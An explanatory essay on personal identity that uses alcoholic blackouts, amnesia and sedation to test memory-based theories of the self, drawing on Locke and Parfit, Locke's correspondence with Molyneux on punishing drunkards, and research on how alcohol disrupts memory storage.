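# Amnesia, blackouts and the identity of a mind

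## The question, the cases and the terms

Personal identity is the branch of philosophy that asks what a person is and what makes someone the same person over time. The English philosopher John Locke gave the subject its modern form in the 1690s. Philosophers have argued about it ever since, often using imagined cases in which surgeons swap brains or machines copy bodies. Drink, amnesia and anaesthetics provide real cases. They can disrupt memory or awareness while the body stays alive, and in a blackout the person even keeps talking. Memory, awareness and a living body normally go together, so cases that separate them let us ask which one makes a mind the same mind over time.

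Suppose Ann is at a party. She drinks quickly, and from 11 pm her brain stores nothing of what happens. She doesn't fall asleep. Until 2 am she talks, laughs and argues with a friend about money he borrowed in the spring and hasn't paid back. Then she goes home to bed. She wakes at 9, and her last memory is of someone opening a bottle a little before 11.

Researchers call this a blackout, a period of drinking when the drinker is awake and active but that she later can't fully remember, or can't remember at all. Blackouts are common. According to *Using Alcohol and Sleep Sensors to Understand Blackout Risk*, a 2026 study protocol, about half of young adult drinkers report having had one in the past month. Ann's morning is also typical. *What Happened?* (White, 2003) describes interviews with 50 students who had blacked out, and 52% of them said their first full memory was of waking up the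 next day.

People ask three different things about a night like Ann's, and they often run them together.

Is the woman shouting about the loan at 1 am the same woman who wakes at 9? This question about identity over time is whether the story has one woman in it or two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* calls it the persistence question.

Suppose that at 1 am a stranger in another city is in exactly Ann's state of mind, with the same indignation, the same half-finished thought about money and the same blur of lights. How many subjects are having that experience? Nearly everyone's first answer is two, but some philosophers have argued for one. This is a question about identity at a time, which usually comes up in cases where one body may contain more than one person. For instance, some philosophers conclude that when surgeons cut the main connections between the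 two halves of the brain, two people then share an organism. Ann and the stranger instead have two bodies and, just possibly, one experience between them. Identity at a time is the same sort of identity as identity over time, since in both cases we are counting subjects, whether at a single moment or over a stretch of hours.

Whether Ann feels like herself is a separate question. At 1 am she may feel more herself than she has all week, and at 9, listening to her friends' account, she may not recognise the woman they describe. Her sense of self can be strong or faint, accurate or mistaken, and it can shift from hour to hour without any change in how many women there are. In *Personal Identity and the Self*, Madden distinguishes three layers of this sense. People have a narrative self in so far as they take themselves to have lived through a course of events, a bodily self in so far as they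 experience the present state of their bodies, and a minimal self in so far as they experience themselves as experiencing. A very drunk woman could lose track of her life story and still have no doubt that she is the one who sees the room spinning.

### Two kinds of sameness

Much of the confusion comes from the word "same", which can mean either numerical or qualitative identity. Numerical identity means being one and the same thing. The evening star and the morning star are numerically identical because both names refer to Venus. Qualitative identity means being alike, or in the strict sense exactly alike. Two copies of a book can be exactly alike and still be two books.

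In *The Unimportance of Identity*, the British philosopher Derek Parfit used billiard balls to explain two senses of "same". Two white balls may be exactly alike, but they are still two balls. If we paint one red, it is no longer like its earlier self, but it is still the same ball. He pointed out that the everyday remark "Since her accident, she is no longer the same person" uses both senses at once, because it means that one woman survived the accident and her character changed.

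Ann's friends talk in this way when they say that she's a different person when she drinks. They mean that the same Ann behaves differently when drunk. Taken literally, the remark would mean that someone else had taken her place. Saying that somebody has become a different person presupposes that she existed before the change, so the remark can't be used to show that she has gone. Eminent philosophers have confused these two meanings; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on personal identity gives an example from Bertrand Russell.

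Numerical identity obeys a strict rule, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity* discusses as Leibniz's Law: if x and y are one thing, nothing can be true of x and false of y. The rule still allows a thing to change over time. If the woman who wakes with a headache is the drinker, then she was drunk at 1 and sober at 9. It also follows that she shouted at her friend, whether or not she can remember it.

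The rule does not obviously work in reverse. Philosophers still dispute whether a universe could contain two perfectly indistinguishable spheres and nothing else. If it could, things can match in every quality and still be two. For balls and books, likeness plainly isn't enough to make two things one. The case of the stranger tests whether the same is true of experiences.

Parfit rejected the natural assumption that "Is that her?" always has a yes-or-no answer. On his view, a person's existence consists in the existence of a body and a series of linked mental and physical events. Someone who knew all about those would know everything that had happened, and any remaining question would be about which words to use. He compared this to knowing that several trees are growing together on a hill and then learning that they can be called a copse. He allowed that the question of identity does have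 an answer in nearly all real cases. Still, if he was right, a complete account of Ann's night (what her body did, what her brain kept, which of her intentions lasted until morning) would leave no further fact about her identity to discover.

### Human being, person, subject

Three nouns can stand for Ann, and they don't mean the same.

A human being is a living organism, which Locke called the "man". A person, in Locke's sense, is a being that has reason and can "consider itself as itself" at different times and places. As Madden explains, Locke used "self" for such a being as it appears to itself, and "person" for the same being as others see it in law and morality, where they can hold it to account. In later usage, "person" sometimes just means a human being and sometimes covers a business corporation. Below, the word has Locke's sense unless another is stated.

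A subject of experience is whoever or whatever has an experience. The term is needed because a subject need not be a person. Parfit opens *Reasons and Persons* (1984) by remarking that, like his cat, he often simply does what he wants, and that in doing so he uses no ability that only persons have. A cat with a thorn in its paw is presumably a subject, since something feels the pain, but nobody holds the cat responsible for its past actions. Conversely, a patient in an irreversible vegetative state is, on the usual understanding, a living human being but neither a person nor a subject. Some philosophers doubt that experiences need an owner, so even this minimal notion of a subject assumes a disputed view.

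Ann at 1 am is clearly a human being, and she appears to be a subject. She also seems to be a person, since she gives reasons, knows her own name and holds her friend to a promise. But she can't form lasting memories of that hour, and on some readings of Locke this is enough to make the woman at 9 a different person in the same living body. Counting human beings, subjects and persons may therefore give different totals, so the question of whether she is still "the same mind" is ambiguous until one says which of the three is meant.

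The wording of the question can also presuppose an answer. Asking what makes a person at one time the same as a person at another limits the question to times when a person exists. At 4 am Ann is asleep, perhaps without dreaming, and it is doubtful whether she then meets Locke's definition of a person. The better question, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on personal identity recommends, is what it takes for someone who is a person now to exist at another time, whether or not she is a person then.

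### The conditions compared

People easily confuse blackouts with related conditions, especially passing out. According to *Alcohol and blackouts*, by the Irish health service (HSE), someone in a blackout is conscious and may hold conversations, while someone who passes out has fallen asleep or lost consciousness from drink. Two other related conditions are anterograde amnesia, in which a person cannot form lasting new memories, and retrograde amnesia, in which a person loses memories of what happened before the cause of the amnesia. An alcoholic blackout is mainly a short spell of anterograde amnesia.

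The last column of the table covers what the person could draw on at the time, not what would come back on waking.

| Condition | Is there experience at the time? | Does the brain store it? | Are old memories and the life story available? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackout | Yes, to judge by behaviour | No if complete, partly if fragmentary. Disputed: some may be failures of recall | Yes |
| Passing out | None if unconscious; if asleep, as for sleep | Little or nothing | No |
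| Anterograde amnesia | Yes | Little or nothing | Old memories yes. Disputed: whether a life story survives |
| Retrograde amnesia | Yes | Yes, unless the patient has both kinds | Old memories partly or mostly lost. Disputed: how much of the life story remains |
| Sedation | Yes when light. Disputed when deep | Depends on the drug and the dose | Yes when light, no when deep |
| Dreamless sleep | Disputed | Little, if there is anything to store | No |

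In the blackout row, older memories and the last few moments are both still available, which is how Ann can follow a sentence to its end and quote the sum her friend owes. White cites an early investigator whose intoxicated subjects could converse but couldn't remember what they had said or done five minutes before. The row's storage entry is less certain. Lee, Roh and Kim (2009), in *Alcohol-Induced Blackout*, cite evidence that some blackouts come from a failure to retrieve memories as well as from a failure to store them, and they note that in fragmentary blackouts a reminder often brings something back. That difference could matter a good deal to anyone who thinks a person's identity depends on memory, since having a memory she can't reach is different from having no memory at all.

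Nobody at the party could have been certain that she was in a blackout. According to *Binge Drinking and the Young Brain*, a 2018 review, no objective test shows that someone is in one, and researchers rely on what drinkers later say they can't remember.

The American Society of Anesthesiologists grades sedation on a scale that Ipas' *Clinical Updates in Reproductive Health* reprints. Under minimal sedation patients respond normally to speech, and under moderate sedation they still respond purposefully to speech or a light touch. Under deep sedation they respond purposefully only to repeated or painful stimulation, and under general anaesthesia even pain does not rouse them. These grades measure responsiveness, and *Ketamine Across the Dose–State Continuum* makes clear that responsiveness does not always match experience. The scale therefore cannot settle whether patients at the deepest levels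 experience anything.

Whether new memories are stored depends on the drug. The review *Neuropsychopharmacological effects of midazolam on the human brain* reports that midazolam, a common sedative, has a strong anterograde effect. The trial *Recovery of memory retention after anesthesia with remimazolam* provides an even closer match to Ann. It compared remimazolam, a drug of the same family, with the anaesthetic propofol. Both groups kept their memories from before the anaesthetic. The researchers tested patients once they had come round enough to give their own names, and only the propofol group retained what came next. The remimazolam patients knew who they were but, like Ann, were not storing what was happening to them.

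Dreamless sleep may not be a blank in consciousness, although it looks like the one clear case. In *Does Consciousness Disappear in Dreamless Sleep?*, Windt, Nielsen and Thompson (2016) call the belief that it is a blank the "default view" and argue that it is too simple. If dreaming means seeming to be present in a world, then sleepers can have experiences that are not dreams, such as a stray image, a thought, a bodily sensation, or perhaps bare awareness with no content. They leave open whether sleep also includes periods of unconsciousness.

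Michalak, Marzoli and colleagues (2026) have since measured part of this in *Immersive NREM2 dreaming preserves subjective sleep depth against declining sleep pressure*. Over several nights, they woke 44 healthy adults 1,024 times from NREM2, a stage of intermediate depth that takes up about half the night. In 432 reports the sleepers recalled an experience, and in 364 they felt that they had been experiencing something but couldn't say what. Only 228 reports, about 23% on average, were of no experience, and when the researchers pressed those sleepers further, roughly half chose a bare sense of being present or of time passing over complete unconsciousness. Because these reports were made after the fact, a sleeper who had an experience but stored no trace of it would report a blank, as Ann does.

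### What might make a mind one and the same

Ann's case shows the difference between how we find out who did something and what makes that person the one who did it. Fingerprints can convince a court that the accused is the burglar, but nobody thinks that having those fingerprints is what makes someone the burglar. Memory is also evidence. When Ann remembers arriving at the party, that is a good reason to believe she arrived. Her blank after 11 takes away her own evidence about the argument, and whether it takes away anything else is a further question.

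Some philosophers think it does, because on their view memory is what makes a mind the same mind over time. Locke is the usual source for this view. Most later writers in this tradition also count lasting beliefs, intentions and traits of character. They call the direct links between a mind at two times psychological connectedness, which comes in degrees. Overlapping chains of strong links make up what they call psychological continuity. Ann wakes with no memory of the argument, but she probably still wants her money back, and that desire would link her to her earlier self.

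Another candidate is similarity. If a mind's identity depended only on its state, a close enough match anywhere would be the same mind, and the stranger in the other city could count as Ann's other half at 1 am. The unity might instead lie in a life story, so that an hour belongs to Ann if it has a place in the account she could give of her life. Her friends can tell her about the hours she has forgotten, so one would have to decide whether what she learns from others counts. The remaining psychological candidate is higher brain function, the capacity for thought and self-awareness that depends largely on the cerebrum, the upper part of the brain. On that view, the question is whether Ann kept this capacity through the night, even if she was not using it at 4 am.

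A rival to all four views holds that Ann is a living organism, or a living brain, and remains herself as long as it stays alive, whatever happens to her memories, character or story. The first version, that people are organisms, is called animalism. The two versions disagree about brain transplants. Animalists generally say that Ann would stay behind without her brain, while the others say that she would go with it. This difference doesn't matter for the night of the party, because her body and brain stayed together.

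## What alcohol does to memory, awareness and personality

Alcohol affects some parts of a mind more than others. The amount that gives Ann a blackout nearly stops one kind of memory but harms the others much less.

### How a drunk brain loses an evening

Psychologists often divide memory into stages. Sights and sounds last a few seconds in sensory memory. Whatever a person attends to passes into short-term memory, which holds it for seconds, or for minutes if she rehearses it, and part of it then goes into long-term storage. According to White, alcohol mainly disrupts the transfer into long-term storage. Drunk people can usually repeat what they have just heard and remember it for a minute or more if nothing distracts them, and they can usually recall what they learned before they began drinking. In an early experiment that he describes, drunk subjects learned pairs such as the letter B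 with the month January. They recalled these pairs poorly after a minute or more, but they still knew pairs they had learned sober.

So when Ann's friend tells her at 1 am that he will pay on Friday, she understands him and can reply. Ten minutes later, after someone has turned up the music, she may well ask him again when he will pay.

The transfer depends on the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain that combines information from other regions into memories of events. Neurologists learned this largely from a patient known as H.M. In 1953 surgeons removed most of his hippocampus to control his seizures, and afterwards he could remember his distant past but not form new memories of facts or events. A person in a blackout is in much the same state for a few hours, which led researchers around 1970 to suspect that alcohol disrupts the hippocampus.

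Animal experiments support them. White and a colleague recorded single hippocampal cells in rats looking for food in a Y-shaped maze. Each of these cells normally fires in one particular part of the maze, so together they form a kind of map on which the brain can place events. A dose that would bring a rat's blood alcohol to about 0.16%, twice the legal driving limit in most American states, almost completely stopped one such cell from firing, and the cell took about seven hours to recover. A third of that dose had no significant effect.

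Alcohol also acts on the connections between cells. When a strong, patterned signal passes from one group of neurons to another, the receiving cells respond more strongly to later signals. Neuroscientists call this long-term potentiation and use it as a model of learning. It depends on the NMDA receptor, a protein in the cell membrane that lets in calcium, which sets off lasting changes in the cell. Alcohol interferes with the receptor, so less calcium enters and the connection does not strengthen. Connections that strengthened earlier stay strong, just as Ann remembers lending the money in the spring but not the party. In slices of brain tissue, the interference begins at concentrations that one or two drinks would produce. This fits the evidence from human drinkers, whose memory gets worse gradually, from losing track of a conversation to forgetting the whole night.

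### Testing people in mid-blackout

Drinkers in a blackout can behave so competently that some researchers once thought they must be storing the evening normally and losing it afterwards. *Phenomenological Aspects of the Alcoholic “Blackout”* (Goodwin, Crane and Guze, 1969) describes cases of this competence among alcoholics in hospital. About a quarter of those interviewed had at least once found themselves somewhere with no idea how they had got there. *What Is Actually Happening When You Get Blackout Drunk?* (Felton, 2025) retells the best known case, in which a 39-year-old salesman woke in a strange hotel room in Las Vegas. He was clean-shaven and his clothes were hanging neatly in the closet. The clerk told him he had checked in two days earlier, looking drunk but not very drunk. His last memory was of a bar in St. Louis five days before, and three years later he still had not recovered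 the missing memories.

The story depends on what the salesman could piece together, and it is hard to see how anyone could cross a country while forgetting everything within minutes. He may have stored some memories for longer than that, or he may have relied largely on tickets and room keys to keep track of his trip.

To find out when the memory loss happens, Goodwin, Othmer, Halikas and colleagues (1970) tested ten men while they were drinking, in *Loss of Short Term Memory as a Predictor of the Alcoholic “Blackout”*. They recruited nearly all of the men through an employment office in St. Louis. Most were alcoholics and half had frequent blackouts. Each drank 16 to 18 ounces of bourbon (about half a litre, or twelve standard American drinks) in roughly four hours.

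Every half hour from the end of the first hour, the researchers showed each man a toy for one minute and a one-minute scene from an erotic film. They asked him to recall both after two minutes, after thirty minutes and the next day. The Neurocritic's *Subjects Wanted to Drink Bourbon and Watch Erotic Films* (2012), a blog post that quotes the method at length, mentions that sober men remembered both toys and films very well a day later. That made the films a good choice, because dull material could not explain a failure to remember.

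After two minutes the men generally did well. After thirty minutes, the five with a history of blackouts had no memory of what they had seen or of having seen anything, and they had none the next day either. Throughout, the men could name their old schools and teachers, recall the previous two days and do simple sums. In another test, which Felton describes, Goodwin held up a frying pan, asked the drinkers whether they were hungry and then told them that it was full of dead mice. They remembered this two minutes later but had forgotten it after half an hour.

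The memories were therefore already out of reach while the men were still drinking, so neither sleep nor sobering up caused the loss. Based on results like these, Goodwin, Hill and Hopper classed the blackout as an anterograde amnesia in *Alcoholic Blackouts and Korsakoff’s Syndrome*. White takes the 1970 results as compelling evidence that the events never reached long-term storage. The results make this likely, but a man who cannot recall a toy after half an hour might in principle have stored a memory that he cannot retrieve.

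The comparison between drinkers who blacked out and those who did not is weaker, because each group had only five men. Goodwin and his colleagues suggested that blood alcohol had risen faster in the men who blacked out. The Neurocritic objects that these men already remembered poorly at the first half-hour test, when the two groups had similar blood alcohol levels.

*Alcohol and Memory* describes an experiment in which thirteen male alcoholics drank heavily for 12 to 14 days. Blackouts occurred mostly in men whose short-term memory was failing, and men whose short-term memory held up could recall the previous day normally. White also reports a study in which the psychiatrist Ralph Ryback gave seven hospitalised alcoholics access to alcohol over several days. Five had blackouts, which lasted from nine hours to three days. One of the five could not remember getting ready to hit another man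 over the head with a chair.

If Ann resembles the five men, she is already forgetting during the night, not just the next morning as people usually picture it, and by 1 am she has lost what she said at midnight. Only a few minutes of short-term memory and everything she knew before 11 connect one part of the night to the next. She may still be pursuing the loan at 1 am because she has wanted the money since spring, even though she doesn't remember bringing it up an hour earlier.

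### Complete and fragmentary blackouts

Researchers distinguish two kinds of blackout. In an en bloc, or complete, blackout, drinkers later recall nothing from the period, even when told what happened. It tends to begin at a definite point, and the salesman described his memory going blank "like a curtain dropping". Its end is harder to place because most people fall asleep first. In a fragmentary blackout, drinkers keep some memories and may not notice the gaps until someone mentions what is missing.

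Fragmentary blackouts are far more common than complete ones. Four out of five of the students White interviewed eventually recalled parts of their most recent blackout. Reminders often help such drinkers, which Lee and colleagues attribute to how the brain records events. A memory of an event includes where and when it happened and who was there, and people use these details to recall it. If alcohol disrupts the record of these details, the drinker cannot recall the event unaided, but a friend can supply them by saying "you were on the stairs, with Tom". In a complete blackout, the brain apparently stores no memory that a reminder could bring back.

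Cueing is imperfect evidence because the friend who reminds a drinker of the setting often also tells her what happened. When she feels that it is all coming back, she may partly be picturing what she has just heard.

Getting drunk again may help people remember a little more of a list they learned while tipsy, but there is no good evidence that it brings back memories lost in a blackout. Stories circulate of drinkers who hide money while drunk and can find it only when they are drunk again. If Ann worked like this, her drunk self would have memories that her sober self could not reach. *Alcohol and Recall* (1969) offers some support for this idea. Male volunteers did four memory tasks, drunk or sober, and took further tests a day later. Men who had learned while drunk recalled more if they were drunk again for the test, though their ability to recognise things they had seen did not change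 significantly with their state. White reports that a later experiment with word lists found no such benefit, and that researchers failed to recover forgotten events by making people drunk again. Lee and colleagues cite a similar failure in people with fragmentary blackouts.

Alcohol may also weaken memories formed before it takes effect. Lee and colleagues describe a study in which rats learned something while sober and then received a very high dose of alcohol. Their memory of what they had learned was poor over the next day or two. If people respond the same way, Ann could forget the start of the party, when she had hardly drunk anything, so the start of the gap in her memory would not show when her brain began to fail. There is still no evidence of this effect in people.

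### Who blacks out, and at what level of alcohol

In the 1940s, E. M. Jellinek surveyed members of Alcoholics Anonymous and concluded that blackouts were a powerful sign of alcoholism. Goodwin's interviews with 100 hospitalised alcoholics undermined this, because 36 of them had never knowingly had one. The others generally had their first blackout well into their illness, according to *Alcoholic "Blackouts"*, a report of those interviews. Blackouts are also common among people who are not alcoholics. White and colleagues surveyed 772 undergraduates and found that, of those who had ever drunk alcohol, 51% had blacked out at least once and 40% had in the past year. Women blacked out as often as men over a two-week period, although they drank less.

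The blood alcohol level at which blackouts begin varies. In a study of people arrested for drink-related offences, cited in *The Burden of Alcohol Use*, the estimated probability of a blackout of either kind reached 50% at a blood alcohol level of 0.22%, and that of a complete blackout reached 50% at 0.31%. In Ryback's experiment, some blackouts began at 0.14%. The 108 young adults in *Blackouts*, a thesis, reported both kinds across a wide range of levels.

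Some people are more prone to blackouts than others. According to *Binge Drinking and the Young Brain*, a study of 2,324 pairs of Australian twins found that genes accounted for about half of the variation in whether people ever black out. The review also describes a brain-imaging experiment with 24 students, half of whom had had fragmentary blackouts in the past year. When sober, the two groups performed alike on a memory task and showed similar brain activity. After drinking to a blood alcohol level of 0.08%, the American driving limit, the students with a history of blackouts showed less activity than the others in parts of the frontal and parietal lobes while learning and recalling the setting of what they had seen. Frontal regions help the hippocampus form memories, so alcohol's effect on the hippocampus probably does not fully explain blackouts. The experiment cannot show whether these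 students were born more sensitive to alcohol or became so by drinking.

How fast a person drinks also matters. Ryback noticed that all his patients' blackouts followed a rapid rise in blood alcohol, while two men who became extremely drunk more slowly had none. Gulping drinks and drinking on an empty stomach are therefore risky. In *Transdermal alcohol concentration features predict alcohol-induced blackouts in college students* (2024), Richards, Glenn and colleagues tested the idea outside the laboratory. Over four weekends, 79 students wore wrist sensors that measure alcohol through the skin, and each morning they answered questions about the night before. They reported 147 blackouts, only 18 of them complete.

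Blackouts were more likely on days when people's alcohol level rose faster, peaked higher or kept rising for longer. These three measures are hard to separate because a level that rises quickly usually rises high. In a statistical model that included both speed and peak, only the peak predicted blackouts. In a model with all three, only the length of the rise did. The older advice to avoid fast drinking because it causes blackouts is sound, but speed may matter largely because it takes people to a higher level.

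### Catching a blackout as it happens

Nearly all these figures come from people reporting afterwards what they do not remember. Jennifer Merrill, an American researcher on drinking, summed up the difficulty: "We are asking people to remember what they forgot." She and a team led by Mary Beth Miller tried to do better by bringing Goodwin's half-hour test to parties. *Predictive value of real-time memory tests in identifying alcohol-induced blackouts in situ* (2026) describes the study. Over 30 days, 63 adults aged 18 to 30 with a history of memory loss from drinking looked at an image on their phones while drinking and tried to recall it 15 minutes later. The next day they reported whether they had blacked out.

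People reported no blackout on 92% of the days when they recalled every image. Failing a test was a much less reliable sign, because people reported a blackout on only 39% of the days when they failed at least one. Brown University School of Public Health's *Study tests whether a simple memory quiz while drinking can spot alcohol blackouts* (2026) reports that only about 60% of blackouts came with a failed test, and that 99% of people who passed every test reported no complete blackout.

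Some drinkers surely failed the test because they were at a party and paid little attention to the phone. But the mismatch also suggests that memory is patchy when people are drunk. Someone can forget an image within 15 minutes and still remember the evening, or remember the image and forget the walk home. A more basic limit of the method is that the researchers checked the test against the drinkers' own reports, so they cannot tell which was wrong when the two disagreed.

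The morning after is also a poor time to ask drinkers what they remember. Jackson, Donaldson and Dering (2021), in *The morning after the night before*, tested people with at least nine blackouts in the past year and found that their recall was still worse than usual within 20 hours of a blackout, even though they were sober again. Recall can also improve during the day, which is why drinkers in the 2026 study *Daily-Level Drinking Motives as Predictors of Transdermal Alcohol Concentration and Alcohol-Induced Blackouts* answered its eight questions in the evening as well as in the morning.

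What people report the next morning is a bad measure of what they experienced, however well it measures memory. The men in Goodwin's study described the film scenes to him and discussed them, yet the next day half of them would have sworn that there had been no film. Anyone relying on their word alone would have wrongly concluded that nothing had happened. Any doubt that these men experienced the scenes as they spoke about them would have to rest on something other than the forgetting, since the men who remembered behaved in much the same way at the time.

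Alcohol changes experience, at least at lower doses. In *The power of Dionysus*, participants rated their state of mind before and after drinking red wine containing 41 grams of alcohol, about three US standard drinks. After the wine, they reported being more aware of the present moment and less aware of past memories, expectations and their own bodies. Everyone drank wine, so the change may have come partly or wholly from the pleasant occasion. Still, the ratings make it plausible that Ann's attention had narrowed to the room and the quarrel well before her memory failed.

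### Whether drink changes character

Ann's friends say she is a different person when she drinks, and drinkers say the same about themselves. In earlier surveys, people described their drunk selves as differing from their sober selves on all five broad traits that personality psychologists use: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness. In *An Experimental Investigation of Drunk Personality Using Self and Observer Reports*, Winograd, Steinley and colleagues (2017) tested whether other people could see the difference.

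Researchers invited 156 people to a laboratory in 43 groups of three or four friends of the same sex and gave alcohol to half of them. The groups then did activities designed to bring out different sides of a personality. Participants had described their typical sober and drunk selves two weeks earlier, and they rated themselves twice more during the session. Between 5 and 17 trained raters also judged recordings of each person, using three personality measures.

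The drinkers saw more change in themselves than the raters did. Only the change in extraversion held up across the different measures and for both drinkers and raters. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Personality May Change When You Drink, But Less Than You Think*, Winograd suggests that both sides were partly right, because the drinkers felt inner changes that no observer could detect. People may also fit their view of themselves to a popular idea of what drink does. The experiment does not show which explanation is right, and the drinkers had few chances to be cruel or dishonest during an afternoon with friends in a laboratory. Still, the results count against the notion that another character takes over, because drunk people looked to trained strangers much like sober people who were being more outgoing.

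A person's values are close to what others mean by her character, so moral judgment might be a better place to look for a change. In 2015 the psychologists Aaron Duke and Laurent Bègue asked customers in French bars about two imaginary cases. In one, you can save five workers from a runaway trolley by switching it to a track where it will kill one person. In the other, you can save them only by pushing a man off a footbridge to his death. Customers with more alcohol in their blood tended to be more willing to push the man. The correlations were modest (0.29 among 61 people and 0.32 among 42), and they could have arisen because heavy drinkers differ from other people even when sober.

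Two small experiments, with 40 and 48 volunteers, found no significant effect of alcohol. Paruzel-Czachura, Pypno and colleagues (2021), in *The Drunk Utilitarian Revisited*, then ran a larger one, randomly assigning 329 people to three groups. One group drank juice mixed with alcohol, another drank plain juice and knew it, and the third drank plain juice but was told it contained alcohol. An assistant sprayed this placebo group's drinks with alcohol to make them seem genuine.

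The researchers also addressed a flaw in the trolley cases. Someone who pushes the man in the footbridge case might care more than others do about saving five lives, care less about the rule against killing, or simply be readier to act, and the case provides no way to distinguish these explanations. So they added 48 dilemmas that varied whether the action would do more good than harm and whether a moral rule forbade or required it. This makes it easy to distinguish a person who says yes to everything from one who judges actions by their consequences.

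Alcohol had no significant effect on any of these measures. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average willingness to push the man was 3.12 among the drinkers, 2.62 among those who knew they had only juice and 3.31 in the placebo group. The drinkers also did no worse than the juice group on a short test of careful reasoning. The researchers had predicted that alcohol would make people more willing to push the man and less sensitive to moral rules.

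The study is limited evidence about blackouts, however. The drinkers had an average blood alcohol of 0.069% when they began the dilemmas, about a quarter of the average peak among Goodwin's men who blacked out. They may also have been sobering up by then, and they were answering questions in a quiet laboratory, with no one to argue with. Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues accept that a higher dose might have had an effect, and that giving one would raise ethical questions. Goodwin's bourbon experiment came close to the kind of study needed, but he tested his men on toys, films and sums and did not ask them what they thought was right.

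## Locke's drunkard and the memory account of a person

Locke discussed a case very like Ann's, and his verdict was peculiar enough that his friend William Molyneux, an Irish experimental philosopher and politician, wrote to him to object. According to Boeker's *Locke and William Molyneux*, Molyneux had also prompted the discussion by suggesting that Locke say more about what makes a thing the individual it is. Locke responded by writing *Of Identity and Diversity*, which became chapter 27 of book II in the 1694 edition of his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding*.

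The chapter starts from the idea that what makes something the same over time depends on the kind of thing it is. A lump of matter is the same lump only while it keeps the same atoms. An oak replaces its matter as it grows but is still the same oak, because one life continues through the changes, and Locke says the same of a human being. The identity of a person, however, depends on consciousness, which lets someone think of herself as herself at different times. By consciousness he means the awareness that comes with all thinking, since nobody can see, hear or want something without perceiving that they do.

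For Locke, as far as someone's consciousness can be extended back to past actions or thoughts, "so far reaches the identity of that person". Having the same soul makes no difference. Locke had met a man who believed that his soul had once been Socrates's. Locke denied that this could make the man the same person as Socrates, since the man was conscious of nothing Socrates had done. Conversely, if Locke were as conscious of having seen Noah's flood as of having seen the Thames overflow the previous winter, he would be the person who saw both.

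Locke wanted this account because he cared about reward and punishment. He calls "person" a forensic term, meaning that we use it to hold people responsible for what they do. He asks how being punished for a deed one could never be made conscious of differs from being created miserable.

### Locke's cases

Locke first supposes that Socrates has thoughts in his sleep that he is never conscious of when awake. The sleeping Socrates and the waking Socrates are then different persons, and punishing the waking one for the sleeping one's thoughts would be like punishing a man for what his identical twin did.

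He then considers the objection that if I permanently lost all memory of part of my life, I would surely still be the one who did the things I had forgotten. Locke answers that "I" here refers only to the human being. The same human being did them, but if one human being can have separate consciousnesses at different times, with no communication between them, that human being is different persons at those times. He finds support in the law, which does not punish the sane man for what he did when mad, and in the English habit of saying that someone is "not himself" or "beside himself".

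Neither support is strong. A court may excuse a madman because he did not understand what he was doing, and that reason holds even if he and the sane man are the same person. The idioms are no better evidence than Ann's friends saying she is a different person when she drinks.

Locke's answer also raises a difficulty. If the woman who wakes at 9 is the human being who shouted but not the person who shouted, then something is true of the human being that is false of the person. By Leibniz's Law they should be two things, both in the same place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke on Personal Identity* describes how his interpreters divide over this. Some accept that the person and the human being are distinct, which Locke's principles allow, because he rules out only two things of the same kind in one place. Others take him to mean that sameness is always relative to a kind, so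 one must always ask "the same what?"

People punish a sober man for what he did when drunk, even if he remembers none of it, which suggests that they take him to be the same person. Locke replies that the man is just as much the same person as a sleepwalker is, and that courts are right to punish both.

In the last of these cases, two consciousnesses with no access to each other share a body, one by day and the other by night. Locke thinks the day-man and the night-man are persons as distinct as Socrates and Plato. If one consciousness alternated between two bodies, there would be only one person, just as a man remains the same man when he changes clothes.

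Ann's night is only partly like this case. Neither the day-man nor the night-man remembers the other's life, but Ann at 1 am remembers her sober life, including the loan. Her drunken hours also don't form a second life. The night-man presumably remembers his earlier nights, but drinking again does not bring back what a person lost in a blackout.

### Why the courts may punish him

Locke justifies punishing the drunkard on grounds of evidence. He holds that only persons deserve punishment and that a person extends only as far as consciousness does, so a drunkard who has really lost all consciousness of his deed ought not to suffer for it. But the court can prove that he did it, and he can't prove that he is not conscious of it. A judge who accepted his word would have to accept the same claim from liars. Locke thinks it reasonable to suppose that on the Day of Judgment, when God lays open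 the secrets of all hearts, nobody will have to answer for what he knows nothing of.

So, given what it can know, a court can justly punish someone who did not commit the crime.

Molyneux was unhappy with this, and their letters were published in *Familiar Letters between Mr. Locke and several of his Friends*. In December 1693 he proposed a simpler reason, that drunkenness is itself a crime and one crime can't excuse another. If a poacher shoots at a deer and accidentally kills a man, he is hanged, because he was already breaking the law. A sleepwalker is different because he can't help his condition, and Molyneux said that as a juror he would acquit one.

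Locke replied the next month that this had nothing to do with consciousness and even counted against his own view, because if a court may punish a man for something he is admittedly not conscious of, "it overturns my hypothesis". The poacher, by contrast, knew what he was doing. Locke asked whether Molyneux would punish a man who drinks himself into a fever and commits a crime in an hour of delirium. If not, why punish a man for what he does in a drunken frenzy without a fever? Both men caused their state by drinking, and neither is conscious of his crime.

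Molyneux said he was satisfied, but asked why the law considers a plea of madness and not one of drunkenness, when a man can fake either just as easily. He thought the reason must be that people choose to drink. In May 1694 Locke agreed that because drunkenness is voluntary, a court should not presume in the drunkard's favour that he lacked consciousness, whereas a person who is truly mad suffers a misfortune and has a right to be excused.

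Scholars disagree about how much Locke conceded. *Correspondencia entre Locke y Molyneux acerca de la identidad personal* (Patarroyo, 2009) sets out the dispute. Henry Allison thinks Locke admitted a case in which responsibility extends beyond consciousness, which would be fatal to his theory. Paul Helm and Nicholas Jolley reply that Locke accepted only a rule of evidence, that a court should not take the drunkard's word that he remembers nothing. Boeker also thinks Locke kept his position. The word "presume" favours the defenders, but Patarroyo is right to be uneasy. A man who chose to drink is no more likely to remember his evening than a man whose lemonade someone spiked. If only the second man may use his amnesia as an excuse, the reason must be that the first was at fault for drinking, which is close to what Molyneux had argued all along.

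Loque (2022), in *John Locke e a Identidade Pessoal*, further objects that Locke asks the drunkard for a proof nobody could give, because no one else can look into his memory. Loque's second objection is that the court proves only that this human being did the deed, then infers that he is the same person, although Locke's whole chapter warns against that inference. Loque also thinks Locke pairs the wrong cases, because a drunkard may know what he is doing and forget it later, while a sleepwalker or a madman may not know at the time.

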